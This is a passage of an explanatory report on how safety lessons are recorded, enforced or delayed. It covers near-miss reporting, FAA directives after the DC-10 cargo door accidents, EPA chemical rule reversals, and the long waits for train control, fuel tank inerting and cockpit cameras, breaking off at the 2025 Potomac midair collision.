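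Specific changes are easier to trace, though the credit for them is often shared. NASA says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. AOPA credits ASRS with helping to show why controllers should give an altitude with an approach clearance, which TWA 514's clearance lacked. But the FAA lists that change among its responses to the NTSB's recommendations after the crash. The accident report had already identified the problem, and later ASRS reports could show whether crews were still having trouble with it.

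### Copying the model into hospitals

NASA now runs a similar system for American railways, and it lists health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the fields that have followed its example. An FAA paper that mentions medical providers' use of the model calls it a proven way to "fill in the gaps" left by accident investigations. These claims come from the two agencies behind the original system, and they are about adoption. A hospital could adopt the reporting form and collect many reports but learn very little from them.

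Parts of the aviation design are hard to reproduce in a hospital. The FAA could offer pilots something valuable because it controls their certificates. A nurse may be more afraid of the employer, or of a lawsuit, and a national reporting office can't waive either. (England has since given legal protection, known as a safe space, to what people tell its health care investigators, but that covers investigations and not everyday incident reports.)

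Hospitals' hazards are also more local than aviation's. The FAA can correct a misleading chart once for every pilot who uses it, but if a ward keeps two similar-looking drugs side by side, somebody on that ward has to move them. A report sent to a distant database helps the next patient only if it also reaches that person, and hospitals elsewhere learn from it only if an analyst spots the pattern and tells them.

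Making reports compulsory would produce a bigger archive, but not necessarily a more useful one. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* notes that Billings, who wrote a 1998 paper on applying the ASRS experience to medicine, did not favour mandatory systems. Staff who have to file a form can write just a few guarded words. ASRS gets its best material from people who want to explain what happened and will talk when an analyst rings.

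## How do airworthiness directives and safety rules make a lesson binding?

Near-miss reports and NTSB recommendations are not binding, but a regulator can turn either into law. In aviation it mostly does so with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or limit a type of aircraft or part. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Everyone who flies that type must then act on a fault found in one aircraft.

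### From a defect to an order

The manufacturer often has a fix before the regulator acts, and sends operators a service bulletin, a technical notice explaining what to inspect or replace and how. The bulletin is advice unless the FAA makes it compulsory by writing it into a directive. If the two conflict, operators must follow the directive. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive first and takes comments. When the danger is too urgent for that, it sends an order directly to operators (in the 1970s, by telegram).

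Each directive sets a time limit, which may be a date, a number of flight hours or "prior to further flight". An operator can propose an alternative method of compliance, such as a different fix or a different deadline. The operator can use it once an FAA manager agrees that it is safe enough. After the deadline, every flight without the required work is a separate violation, although the FAA may allow a flight to a repair base.

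Whoever operates an aircraft must comply with the directives that apply to it, so an airline that buys a thirty-year-old jet takes on all of them, even if the previous owner has gone bankrupt. If the new owner alters the part, the directive still applies, and the owner must ask the FAA to approve another way of complying. Kletz's safety newsletter at ICI stopped when his successor retired, but a directive stays in force through retirements and takeovers because it applies to the aircraft rather than to a particular company.

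A directive in one country can also lead regulators elsewhere to act. In one case, Britain's aviation authority made a bulletin mandatory for a British-built airliner whose landing gear could retract by itself if a small switch failed. It notified the FAA under an agreement between the two countries, and the FAA reviewed the findings and decided to act too. If a better fix is developed later, the regulator can amend or replace the directive.

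The FAA can also issue an advisory bulletin, which is weaker than a directive. Revill describes one in *FAA Advises Boeing 757 Freighter Operators to Evaluate Cargo Doors*, about main cargo doors opening in flight. The FAA did not consider this an unsafe condition that warranted a directive. It may well be right, though it has misjudged a cargo door before.

### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas brought the DC-10, a wide-body airliner, into service in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against the latches. An electric motor closed the four latches, and a worker then pulled down a handle that slid a lockpin behind each one and shut a small vent door. If the pins could not slide fully into place, the vent door was supposed to stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurising. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo hatch blew off during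 certification tests in 1970 and that the FAA ordered the problem corrected.

On 12 June 1972, a ramp worker in Detroit could not close the cargo door handle on American Airlines Flight 96, so he forced it with his knee. The vent door sat slightly crooked. He showed it to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure, and the cockpit warning light stayed off. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the cargo door blew out. The cabin floor above the hold partly collapsed, breaking or jamming control cables in it. The crew landed back at Detroit with 11 of the 67 people on board slightly injured.

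The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973) reports that about 120 pounds of force would close the handle without the lockpins in place, and that the latch motor had been short of voltage. Two weeks before the accident, McDonnell Douglas had recommended thicker wiring in a service bulletin. The stated reason was flight delays, because workers had to latch the doors by hand when the motor failed, and this gave airlines no cause to hurry. American was not required to do the work and had not done it.

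On 6 July the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that made it impossible to close the handle and vent door unless the pins were fully engaged. It also asked for vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse. John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flight hours and would make the changes described in two company bulletins within 300 hours. He said the FAA was considering further changes to the lock, but that complete venting might not be feasible.

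Shaffer's letter did not mention a directive, but according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's western office had begun work on one when Shaffer stepped in and settled the matter with the president of the Douglas division. The FAA now acknowledges that it wrote an emergency directive requiring a redesign of the closing mechanism but never released it, and instead accepted the manufacturer's offer to fix the fleet through bulletins. Time called this a "gentleman's agreement".

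Shaffer defended the choice in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* by arguing that a bulletin is as effective as a directive. McDonnell Douglas gave no official explanation for opposing a directive. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* blames the FAA's double duty to promote aviation and keep it safe, since publicity about the door would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival aircraft. Meanwhile Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the doors, predicted in a memo that stayed inside the company that more of them would open in flight and that this would usually destroy the aircraft.

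On 3 March 1974 Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Paris for London, and its rear cargo door blew out at about 11,000 feet. The floor carried more weight than on the American flight, and the damage was worse, cutting the cables to the tail. Six passengers fell out with their seats. The aircraft crashed in the Ermenonville forest 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

Investigators recovered the door and found that it lacked a support plate, which one of the 1972 bulletins had called for to stop anyone forcing the handle. According to McDonnell Douglas's records, the company had fitted the plate. The lockpins and the warning switch were out of adjustment. The door had a viewing port for checking the pins, but it was too small to see through easily, and nobody had looked.

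The French commission of inquiry concluded that regulators should use a directive whenever safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions". The FAA doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash, because the records already showed the work as complete. This is a fair point about the missing plate, since a false entry can hide a failure to follow a directive as easily as a failure to follow a bulletin.

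It is less convincing about the lock as a whole. After the crash, the NTSB pointed out in a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), that the 1972 bulletins predated its recommendation and did not meet it. McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin that did in October 1973, more than four months before the crash. It described a "closed loop" mechanism that kept the vent door open until the latches were locked, but no airline had to install it. If the FAA had ordered a redesign in 1972, the better lock would probably have arrived sooner and reached the whole fleet.

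The FAA issued its first directive within four days of the crash, making the old bulletins compulsory before the next flight. On 22 March, the date of the NTSB's letter, the agency added the closed-loop lock. By December 1975 it had amended the order four times. The final version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), required a specially trained person to check the lockpins before each flight and tell the crew that the doors were locked. Airlines had until 1 July 1974 to fit the new lock, and 6,000 flight hours from April 1975 to fit better warning switches. The special checks were temporary, and an airline could drop them once it had put the switches on all its DC-10s.

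A further directive in 1975 required stronger or better-vented floors on every wide-body in service, including those of Lockheed, Boeing and Airbus. But the FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989. That February, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out of the plane. Three weeks later, a DC-9 freighter crashed in Texas after its door opened. In the 747 case, the NTSB faulted Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after a similar opening in 1987. As late as 2003, the FAA had to order new insulation blankets for some Boeing 767s because the existing ones could interfere with the floor vents. A lesson tied to a type of aircraft still applies when ownership changes, but engineers working on another type may have to learn it again.

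### Keeping the rule and losing the reason

Regulators use general rules for lessons that apply to more than one product. After the Paris crash, the FAA changed its design standards for airliners. An outward-opening door now needs a lock that the crew can inspect directly, and the aircraft must be unable to pressurize to an unsafe level with the door unlocked. The standards don't mention the DC-10. Even the 1975 directive doesn't name Windsor or Paris. It states its purpose in one sentence about improperly secured doors, so a mechanic can follow it without knowing about either accident.

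This is convenient until somebody wants to relax the requirement. American regulators do publish their reasons, in a preamble to each new rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The codified rules leave the preamble out, so finding the accident behind a clause can mean searching decades-old issues. Among industry codes, the National Fire Protection Association's include explanatory notes in an annex, while other bodies may leave the reasoning in committee papers that few plant engineers will see. Good figures on how often the reason disappears are hard to find. But firms see the cost of a rule every year and don't see the accident it prevented, and Morse's warning about Britain's railways, that people weaken a defence when they don't know why it is there, applies to rules as much as to equipment.

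### The chemical accident rule

The Risk Management Program shows how much a general rule can change. The EPA created it in 1996 under the same 1990 law that set up the CSB. Plants holding more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse their worst-case release, run a prevention programme, plan for emergencies and file a summary with the agency.

In April 2013 a fire and explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August, and in January 2017 the EPA tightened the rule. Plants would have to look for the root causes of incidents and bring in outside auditors, and some would have to consider safer technologies. They would also have to share more information with the public and rehearse emergencies with local responders. (Ammonium nitrate, which exploded at West, was not on the rule's list of chemicals,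 and the amendments did not add it.)

EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that the agency paused key provisions of the rule and that most never took effect. Opponents had petitioned the EPA to reconsider, partly because federal investigators had since concluded that someone set the West fire deliberately. In December 2019, under President Trump, the EPA rescinded most of the new prevention measures. In March 2024, under President Biden, it restored many of them and added others, on hazards such as floods and power cuts. A year later, with Trump back in office, it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version, and in February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or weaken much of it.

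In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA argues that parts of the rule duplicate OSHA's standard for the same plants, and that others impose costs without specific data showing that they reduce accidents. The overlap is a reasonable concern, since the 1990 law told the EPA to coordinate with OSHA, and the Senate committee behind it wanted to avoid duplicate requirements. The EPA estimates savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year. Roughly $168 million of that comes from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technologies, although newly built processes in the most heavily regulated group would still have to evaluate them.

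The argument from missing data is weaker. Measures that the EPA suspended before plants had to follow them could not have produced a record of accidents prevented. The agency can fairly say that nobody has proved they work, but its own reversals are part of the reason. (Cost-benefit tests cause similar trouble for other safety rules.)

The 2024 rule requires plants to explain in their filed plans why they have declined certain safety recommendations, such as those on natural hazards or backup power. These explanations would leave a record for the next manager or investigator. The EPA proposes to cut these requirements back, which would save about $130,000 a year nationwide.

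Critics argue that the danger is growing. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) summarises reporting that releases which injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster. The LA School Report commentary *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026) describes a tank near Los Angeles that threatened to explode over the Memorial Day weekend, forcing 50,000 residents to leave. These are good reasons to want effective rules, but they don't show that the 2024 measures would have prevented those accidents, and a count of people living near plants measures exposure more than risk.

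Repealing a rule ends the obligation but leaves the rule's text and the arguments for it in the Federal Register, which is why the EPA could bring back so much of the 2017 rule in 2024. But a plant manager who has watched the EPA adopt the requirements, rescind most of them, restore many and then propose to cut them again might sensibly put off spending money on them until the next election.

In October 2026, OMB's federal regulatory agenda still listed the latest change as a proposal. The law firm Spencer Fane had expected a final version before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 rule remains law until the EPA issues one, but several of its main duties do not begin until May 2027 (Beveridge & Diamond, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, 2026), 14 years after the explosion at West.

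## Why did train control, fuel tank inerting and cockpit cameras wait for decades?

Accident investigators asked the US government to look into automatic train control in 1970, and railways finished installing it in 2020. Investigators suggested filling the empty part of aircraft fuel tanks with inert gas in 1963, and the FAA required something similar in 2008. The NTSB has been asking for cameras in airliner cockpits since 2000. These lessons were still remembered during the delays, and the NTSB put all three on its Most Wanted List and argued for them in public year after year. The people who would have to pay for the changes, or work under them, argued against them.

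### Train control

On the evening of 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, on a single-track branch line with no automatic signals. A dispatcher had ordered the three-car train from Stamford to wait in a siding while an empty nine-car train passed. The engineer of the three-car train drove past the siding at close to 30 mph, and after the crash both copies of the order were still in his back pocket. NTSB's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) concluded that he had probably taken a hand signal from his conductor to mean that he had right of way, and so never read the order. The trains came into view of each other on a curve when they were 554 feet apart, but the longer one alone needed 844 feet to stop.

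Accounts of the casualties differ. The NTSB's original report lists four dead: the engineer and an unauthorised passenger on one train, and the conductor and flagman on the other. It gives the number of injured passengers as about 40 on one page and about 43 on another. The Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control* mentions two deaths, apparently leaving out the second train. A Washington Post story excerpted by the train drivers' union, BLET (2019), gives five dead and 35 injured.

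The NTSB dates its campaign for train control to this accident, but its first request was modest. It asked the Federal Railroad Administration to "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains, and only if Congress first gave the agency the power. Most of the board's other recommendations concerned operating rules. A railway manager reading the recommendations in 1970 would not have thought the board was demanding a national system, so the usual claim of a fifty-year delay is a little unfair.

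The idea grew into positive train control (PTC), in which equipment on the train and beside the track detects when a train is in danger and applies the brakes if the driver does not. According to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak*, engineers designed it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. The NTSB put PTC on its first Most Wanted List in 1990. In 1996, 11 people died in a collision and fire at Silver Spring, Maryland, and in 2005, four crew members died when two freight trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi. The NTSB judged that PTC would have prevented both accidents.

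On 12 September 2008, the engineer of a Metrolink commuter train near Chatsworth, California, was texting and missed a red signal. His train hit a Union Pacific freight train on a single track, killing 25 people and injuring 102. As at Darien, one train should have waited for the other to clear the line. Four days later, the NTSB's *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements* web page still listed the government's work on train control as acceptable but "progressing slowly".

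Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install PTC on the lines it covered. Railways objected mainly to the price, and a standard cost-benefit comparison supported their objection. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost roughly twenty times what it would save. As the deadline approached, Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and let railways apply for more time after that.

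Two accidents during the extension show the harm done by the delay. In December 2017, an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve much too fast at DuPont, Washington, and derailed onto a motorway, killing three passengers. The local transit agency had already identified PTC as the protection for that curve, but passenger service began before it was working. Two months later, at Cayce, South Carolina, the freight railway CSX had suspended its signals, partly to upgrade them for PTC. Somebody left a switch open, and an Amtrak train ran into a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew.

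The railways met the final deadline for positive train control (PTC), 31 December 2020. NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents since Darien that PTC could have prevented, the last of them at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. The Belfer Center puts the toll at 305 deaths and 6,883 injuries, and counts 82 recommendations that the board issued over that period. The accident and casualty totals assume that every train involved would have had working equipment on a line that PTC covered, so they are probably a little high.

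PTC coverage still has gaps. In 2019 the NTSB complained to senators that the Federal Railroad Administration had exempted more than 1,400 miles of freight railways' track that Amtrak uses, some of it without signals. PTC also does not protect trains from a lorry stuck on a level crossing, or from a culvert that gives way under the track, as one did at Bordulac.

### Fuel tanks

Fuel vapour needs oxygen and a spark to explode. Ordinary air is about 21 percent oxygen, and according to AIN's *New fuel tank rules will make everyone safer* (2008), the vapour is hard to ignite once the oxygen falls below roughly 12 percent. Inerting keeps the oxygen below that level. In the systems airlines now use, a filter called an air separation module removes much of the oxygen from compressed air supplied by the engines and sends the nitrogen-rich remainder into the space above the fuel.

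In December 1963, lightning ignited fuel vapour in a Pan American Boeing 707 near Elkton, Maryland, and all 81 people on board died. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated air accidents, suggested inert gas as one possible remedy, but the FAA did not require it.

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing 230 people. Investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapour in its nearly empty centre fuel tank, though the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) compared the accident with explosions on the ground in Manila in 1990 and Bangkok in 2001. All three happened in warm weather, in centre tanks that were empty or nearly so. On many Boeing and Airbus models the air conditioning equipment sits under this tank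 and heats it, and the FAA estimated that the vapour in tanks heated this way was explosive 12 to 24 percent of the time.

The agency first tried to eliminate ignition sources. It issued about 100 airworthiness directives and, in 2001, a rule that made manufacturers search their designs for anything that could ignite a tank. The Air Transport Association (ATA), which represented the big American airlines, thought this was enough. In *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, its presentation on the later inerting proposal, ATA argued that removing ignition sources would by itself bring the risk below one explosion in a billion flight hours.

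The manufacturers' reviews did not remove every ignition risk. After the reviews ended, the FAA learned that a badly fitted screw could fall into the windings of an Airbus A320 fuel pump and make a spark. Somebody left a cover off a Boeing 777 during maintenance, and the aircraft flew for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have lit the vapour. In 2006 the wing tank of a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground at Bangalore. Mechanics had fitted protective sleeves to its pump wires to prevent this, but the sleeves had worn out early. The FAA concluded that it would never find every source of ignition, which seems right, since several of these were mistakes that nobody had made before.

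Cost delayed inerting. Early estimates ran as high as $36 billion, according to Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008). FAA engineers then developed a much cheaper way to make nitrogen on board and flight-tested prototypes on an Airbus A320 and on Boeing 737s and 747s. By 2008 the estimate for the whole industry was about $1 billion.

The rule came out that July, 12 years after TWA 800. It limits how much of the time a tank may hold flammable vapour but lets manufacturers choose the method, so they could also use foam that stops an explosion from spreading. New aircraft with high-risk tanks had to comply from 2009, and airlines had until about 2017 to convert some 2,700 older ones. Cargo aircraft already in service were exempt. An FAA director explained that the benefits of converting them were hard to quantify beyond "the value of the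 pilots".

### What an explosion is worth

That remark sounds callous, but it follows from how American regulators have to work. Under a 1993 presidential order, an agency may issue a rule only after deciding that its benefits justify its costs. If the main benefit is fewer deaths, the agency needs to put a dollar value on each death prevented, usually called the value of a statistical life.

The sum is what a group of people would pay to prevent one death among them, without knowing whose. If a million people would each pay $5.50 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of dying, they would spend $5.5 million and, on average, save one life. The FAA used that figure for fuel tanks. Airline associations wanted $3 million, which the Department of Transportation had used until then, while the EPA was using $7 million, more than twice the department's earlier figure.

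The FAA's calculation for the inerting rule went like this:

1. Without any precautions, it expected one explosion for every 100 million hours flown by aircraft with heated centre tanks. The passenger aircraft in question would fly 364 million hours by 2042, which gives 3.64 explosions.
2. It assumed that the work on sparks would prevent half of these, leaving 1.82.
3. Airlines would need years to install the equipment, and some explosions might happen first. The rule would therefore prevent about 1.5.
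4. An average explosion would cost about $1 billion. Most of this was for the people killed (142 if it happened in the air, 14 on the ground), and the rest included the aircraft and $292 million in lost business as frightened passengers stayed at home.
5. Many of the explosions lay decades ahead, and the FAA reduced future sums by 7 percent for each year of waiting. At that rate a death prevented in 20 years counts for about a quarter of one prevented today.

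The FAA issued the rule even though its central estimate put the benefits at $657 million and the costs at $1,012 million in present value, a net cost of $355 million.

The answer depends heavily on the value assigned to a life and the number of explosions the work on sparks is assumed to prevent, and nobody could check either assumption. The table gives the benefits, in millions of dollars, for different combinations of the two. The costs are $1,012 million in every case.

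| Value of a prevented death | Sparks work prevents 25% | Prevents 50% | Prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 704 | 469 | 235 |
| $5.5 million | 989 | 657 | 330 |
| $8 million | 1,242 | 828 | 414 |

The benefits exceed the costs in only one of the nine combinations. If the FAA had used a discount rate of 3 percent instead of 7, they would have done so in two. The ATA thought that the work on sparks would prevent 90 percent of explosions, which would have cut the central estimate of the benefit to roughly $130 million. It supplied no data for that figure, and the FAA cited a study by Sandia National Laboratories that found 50 percent reasonable. But the 50 percent was also a judgement, and the FAA had to revise its original assumption of one explosion every 60 million hours after airlines and manufacturers complained.

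The FAA went ahead because it considered another explosion almost certain and now had a practical way to prevent it. It also pointed out that preventing one crash of an aircraft with 190 people on board by 2012 would repay the whole cost. This is a reasonable way to assess rare disasters, because an average over 1.5 accidents doesn't describe anything that can happen. But the agency did not apply the test consistently. It left out existing cargo aircraft because of the cost, but included 88 new ones at a cost of $37 million, for benefits it estimated at less than $1 million.

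### Cockpit cameras

EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, half an hour after leaving New York, killing all 217 people on board. The NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs. The Egyptian authorities rejected this, and no recording showed what anybody in the cockpit had done with their hands. In April 2000, while the two sides were still arguing, the NTSB asked the FAA to require cameras in all aircraft already required to carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder. The cameras were to give a colour view of the whole cockpit and be installed by 1 January 2005. The NTSB later rated the FAA's response unacceptable.

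The Air Current, an aviation news service, has followed the correspondence since then. The FAA first referred the question to an outside technical committee, over the NTSB's objections. In December 2001 the committee found cameras feasible but wanted privacy protections settled before cameras became compulsory. In 2005 the FAA replied that it had seen no compelling evidence that cameras were needed, and it repeated this for 15 years. It did not give privacy and security as its reasons until June 2020, though pilots had been making that argument all along.

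Pilots oppose cockpit cameras partly because of how voice recordings have been used. They accepted the voice recorder on the understanding that only accident investigators would use the recordings, but television news then played the crew's idle chat from a Delta crash in 1988. Congress stopped the media from obtaining such tapes from American accidents, but not from accidents abroad, and in 2000 a network broadcast the recording from an American Airlines crash in Colombia. Prosecutors and employers have also used recordings against pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argues that video would make all of this worse.

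ALPA also doubts that video would help. It says that images are easy to misread and that money would be better spent on improving flight data, or on equipment that prevents accidents, such as receivers that show pilots nearby aircraft. In 2015, after the loss of Air France 447 and the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370, the NTSB renewed the request it had been making for 15 years, and the union called it a "premature overreaction" (AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Cockpit Cameras on Airlines*).

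In June 2023 a bill in the House of Representatives would have required video recorders in airliners, but the requirement was gone from the next version a month later. The same legislation did lead to a rule on voice recorders in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reports that recorders in new aircraft must keep the last 25 hours of sound instead of two. The NTSB notes in its *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* that thousands of aircraft already in service can still record over all but the last two hours.

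The crash of Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, at Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 killed 260 people and revived the argument about cockpit cameras. According to the preliminary report, the engines' fuel switches moved to cutoff just after take-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. A camera would probably have shown whether either pilot moved the switches, and which one.

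Two months later, an advisory committee set up by the FAA opposed requiring cameras in airliners. FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025) lists three chairs, including one from ALPA and one from the airlines' trade association. In FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), the committee largely repeated the pilots' arguments but added a good practical one. American airliners fly to countries where prosecutors could seize a recording and officials might leak it, and no American law can prevent this. As an example of how video can mislead, the committee said it may show a pilot's foot on a moving rudder pedal, but not whether the foot is pushing the pedal or following it.

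The committee proposed instead recording what the cockpit screens display and which switches move. This would preserve a lot of evidence without showing anyone's face, but it would not have settled the question in the Air India case, because investigators already knew that the switches had moved.

The same committee recommended cameras for helicopters in commercial charter and air taxi service. Pilots of small aircraft mostly have no union, and some manufacturers acted before a rule required them to. Robinson, which makes light helicopters, introduced cockpit recorders in 2021. In June 2025 Australian investigators published a report on a Robinson R66 that had broken up in flight, the first such accident for which they had video. Experts had disagreed for decades about whether pilots or the design caused these break-ups. The video and flight data showed that both had contributed, and Robinson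 has changed the design and is revising its advice to pilots. The case is the best evidence so far that ALPA is wrong to call the benefits of cameras overrated, although light helicopters record much less other data than airliners do.

American airliners still don't have to carry cockpit cameras, and neither do Canadian ones. Canada's safety board recommended them in 2003, after a Swissair jet crashed off Nova Scotia with smoke in the cockpit. TSB (2026) lists the recommendation as closed but rates the response only "Satisfactory in Part".

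### Why the waits were so long

A board can recommend equipment without working out whether it is worth the money. At a hearing in 2004, an NTSB investigator said of cockpit cameras that "the costs are low" (HeraldNet's *Pilots fight cockpit cameras*). More than twenty years later, the FAA's committee still could not estimate those costs. It expected that an airliner would need five or six cameras, with crash protection and their own power supply, and noted that nobody was making a recorder certified to the relevant standard. Nobody has much reason to make one while no airline has to buy it. The NTSB is right not to limit its recommendations to what it guesses regulators will accept. But if it doesn't estimate the cost, it leaves that difficult work to the regulator, which may be slow to do it.

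The cost-benefit test favours waiting. A few firms bear the costs immediately and can document them in detail. Airbus told the FAA that the agency had underestimated the cost of inerting for Airbus aircraft by a factor of two or three, and the FAA raised its figures by a factor of 1.6. The passengers whose lives would be saved will never know it, so hardly anyone argues for the benefits. Partial fixes weaken the case further, because inerting could not be credited with preventing explosions that the work on sparks had already prevented.

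PTC does even worse on a cost-benefit test. At the FAA's value of $5.5 million per life, preventing all 305 deaths in the NTSB's count would be worth about $1.7 billion. Preventing the injuries would add to that, but the system cost several times as much. A regulator acting alone would have struggled to justify it, so it took Congress, which does not have to pass a cost-benefit test, to require it. Congress then held it up. On the fiftieth anniversary of the Darien crash, the trade magazine ISHN attributed the remaining delay mostly to "Congressional interference", presumably meaning the deadline extensions.

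Technology explains some of the delay for inerting but very little of it for cameras. Once the price of inerting came down, airlines could no longer say it was unaffordable. Video recorders were good enough in 2000, and phones and cars have since made them cheap. But pilots, who have a say in the decision, object to being filmed, and that objection can't easily be settled with money or removed by better cameras.

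All three proposals also depended on a disaster. Chatsworth led to the PTC law, and TWA 800 led to the research that made inerting affordable. But the EgyptAir, Malaysia Airlines and Air India disasters have not led to a camera requirement. That may be because a camera would not have saved anyone on those flights. It only helps investigators afterwards, so its benefit depends on how many later accidents a better explanation might prevent, which is unknown. The FAA had the same difficulty with recorders for small aircraft. It estimated the cost at up to $180 million but could not quantify the benefits.

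### Was any of it justified?

The delay over inerting after 1996 is the easiest to defend. A $36 billion rule in 1997 would have been a poor use of money that could have saved more lives elsewhere, and the FAA spent the time working on spark prevention and a cheaper inerting system. Between TWA 800 and 2005, it counted only one more explosion in a heated centre tank worldwide, on the ground in Bangkok. The delay during the 33 years between Elkton and TWA 800 is harder to excuse, since inerting was expensive partly because nobody had put enough effort into making it cheaper.

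How reasonable the delay in PTC looks depends largely on the starting date. A national system would have been a lot to ask in 1970, but the Darien branch lacked even the ordinary automatic signals that other lines already had. By 1990 the NTSB was asking for PTC itself. After 2008, railways could fairly argue that seven years was too short to equip thousands of locomotives and tens of thousands of miles of track, but that did not justify running passenger trains through the DuPont curve before its protection was ready. The NTSB later recommended keeping passenger trains off new or rebuilt lines until PTC works, which would have cost very little by comparison.

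Privacy was a good reason to delay cockpit cameras in 2000. It is a weaker reason now, because the government has had 26 years to write the protections that everybody agrees are necessary. Congress did part of this in 2024, when it told the FAA to protect voice recordings from unauthorised disclosure and restrict their use to official investigations. Recordings could still leak abroad, which might justify starting with domestic flights. The FAA's earlier position, that there was no compelling evidence, looks worse in hindsight, because the agency avoided the privacy dispute for 15 years when the two sides might have been negotiating.

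### What the record did in the meantime

The records the NTSB built up during the wait for train control are a large part of why Congress could pass a law within weeks of the Chatsworth collision. The board already had a specific remedy and a list of accidents going back to 1969, so Congress did not need to commission a study of how to prevent such collisions. Without those records, a single collision caused by a texting driver might have led only to a ban on phones.

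Old reports let the FAA see a pattern in fuel tank explosions that no single accident could reveal. Investigators did not identify the spark in New York, Manila or Bangkok, but comparing the three accidents suggested that the danger lay in warm, nearly empty centre tanks. That led to a remedy that works whatever the source of the spark. The FAA also used these accidents to derive the rate on which its whole calculation rests.

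Recommendations also outlast the people who write them. The NTSB asked CSX to install PTC after the Silver Spring collision in 1996 and closed the request as acceptable in January 2021. Few companies would keep such a demand open for 25 years against their own financial interest. The letters on cameras have been less useful, but because they are public, anyone can see that the FAA gave new reasons for the same answer in 2020.

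Some operators acted before any rule required them to. Amtrak, for example, had put a camera in the cab of the locomotive that derailed at DuPont, so investigators could see and hear what the crew did before the curve. But the NTSB's reports could not force a railway or an airline to spend money, and people kept dying in the kinds of accidents the board had already explained. *Up in the Air*, an analysis by InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center of the board's aviation recommendations since 2000, found the same two reasons, cost and competing priorities, behind other long delays at the FAA.

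## Why did recorded warnings not prevent the 2025 Washington midair collision?

The collision over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025 is harder to explain than the long waits for train control and cockpit cameras, because the FAA could have removed much of the danger by moving a helicopter route. Air traffic controllers had proposed this after a near miss in 2013.

### The collision

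At 8:48 p.m. an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew had planned to land on the main runway, but the tower asked them to use the shorter runway 33, which brought them in low over the river's east bank. The helicopter was following the same bank on Route 4, an FAA-charted helicopter route.

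Route 4 had a ceiling of 200 feet. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told senators that a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach, and closer if it drifted over the water. The Black Hawk was at about 278 feet. Its crew had twice told the tower that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it by eye, which controllers call visual separation. But it was dark, the jet was one of five approaching from the south, and the crew had blocked part of an instruction to pass behind the jet by pressing their own microphone button.

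### What the controllers knew

The 2013 near miss also involved a military helicopter and a regional jet, in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), one member knew that the proposal had gone to the tower's manager but never heard of a reply. Another remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or "continuity of government operations". The group raised the idea again in later years. Investigators could not obtain any record of these requests or of a reply, so they had to rely on what members remembered.

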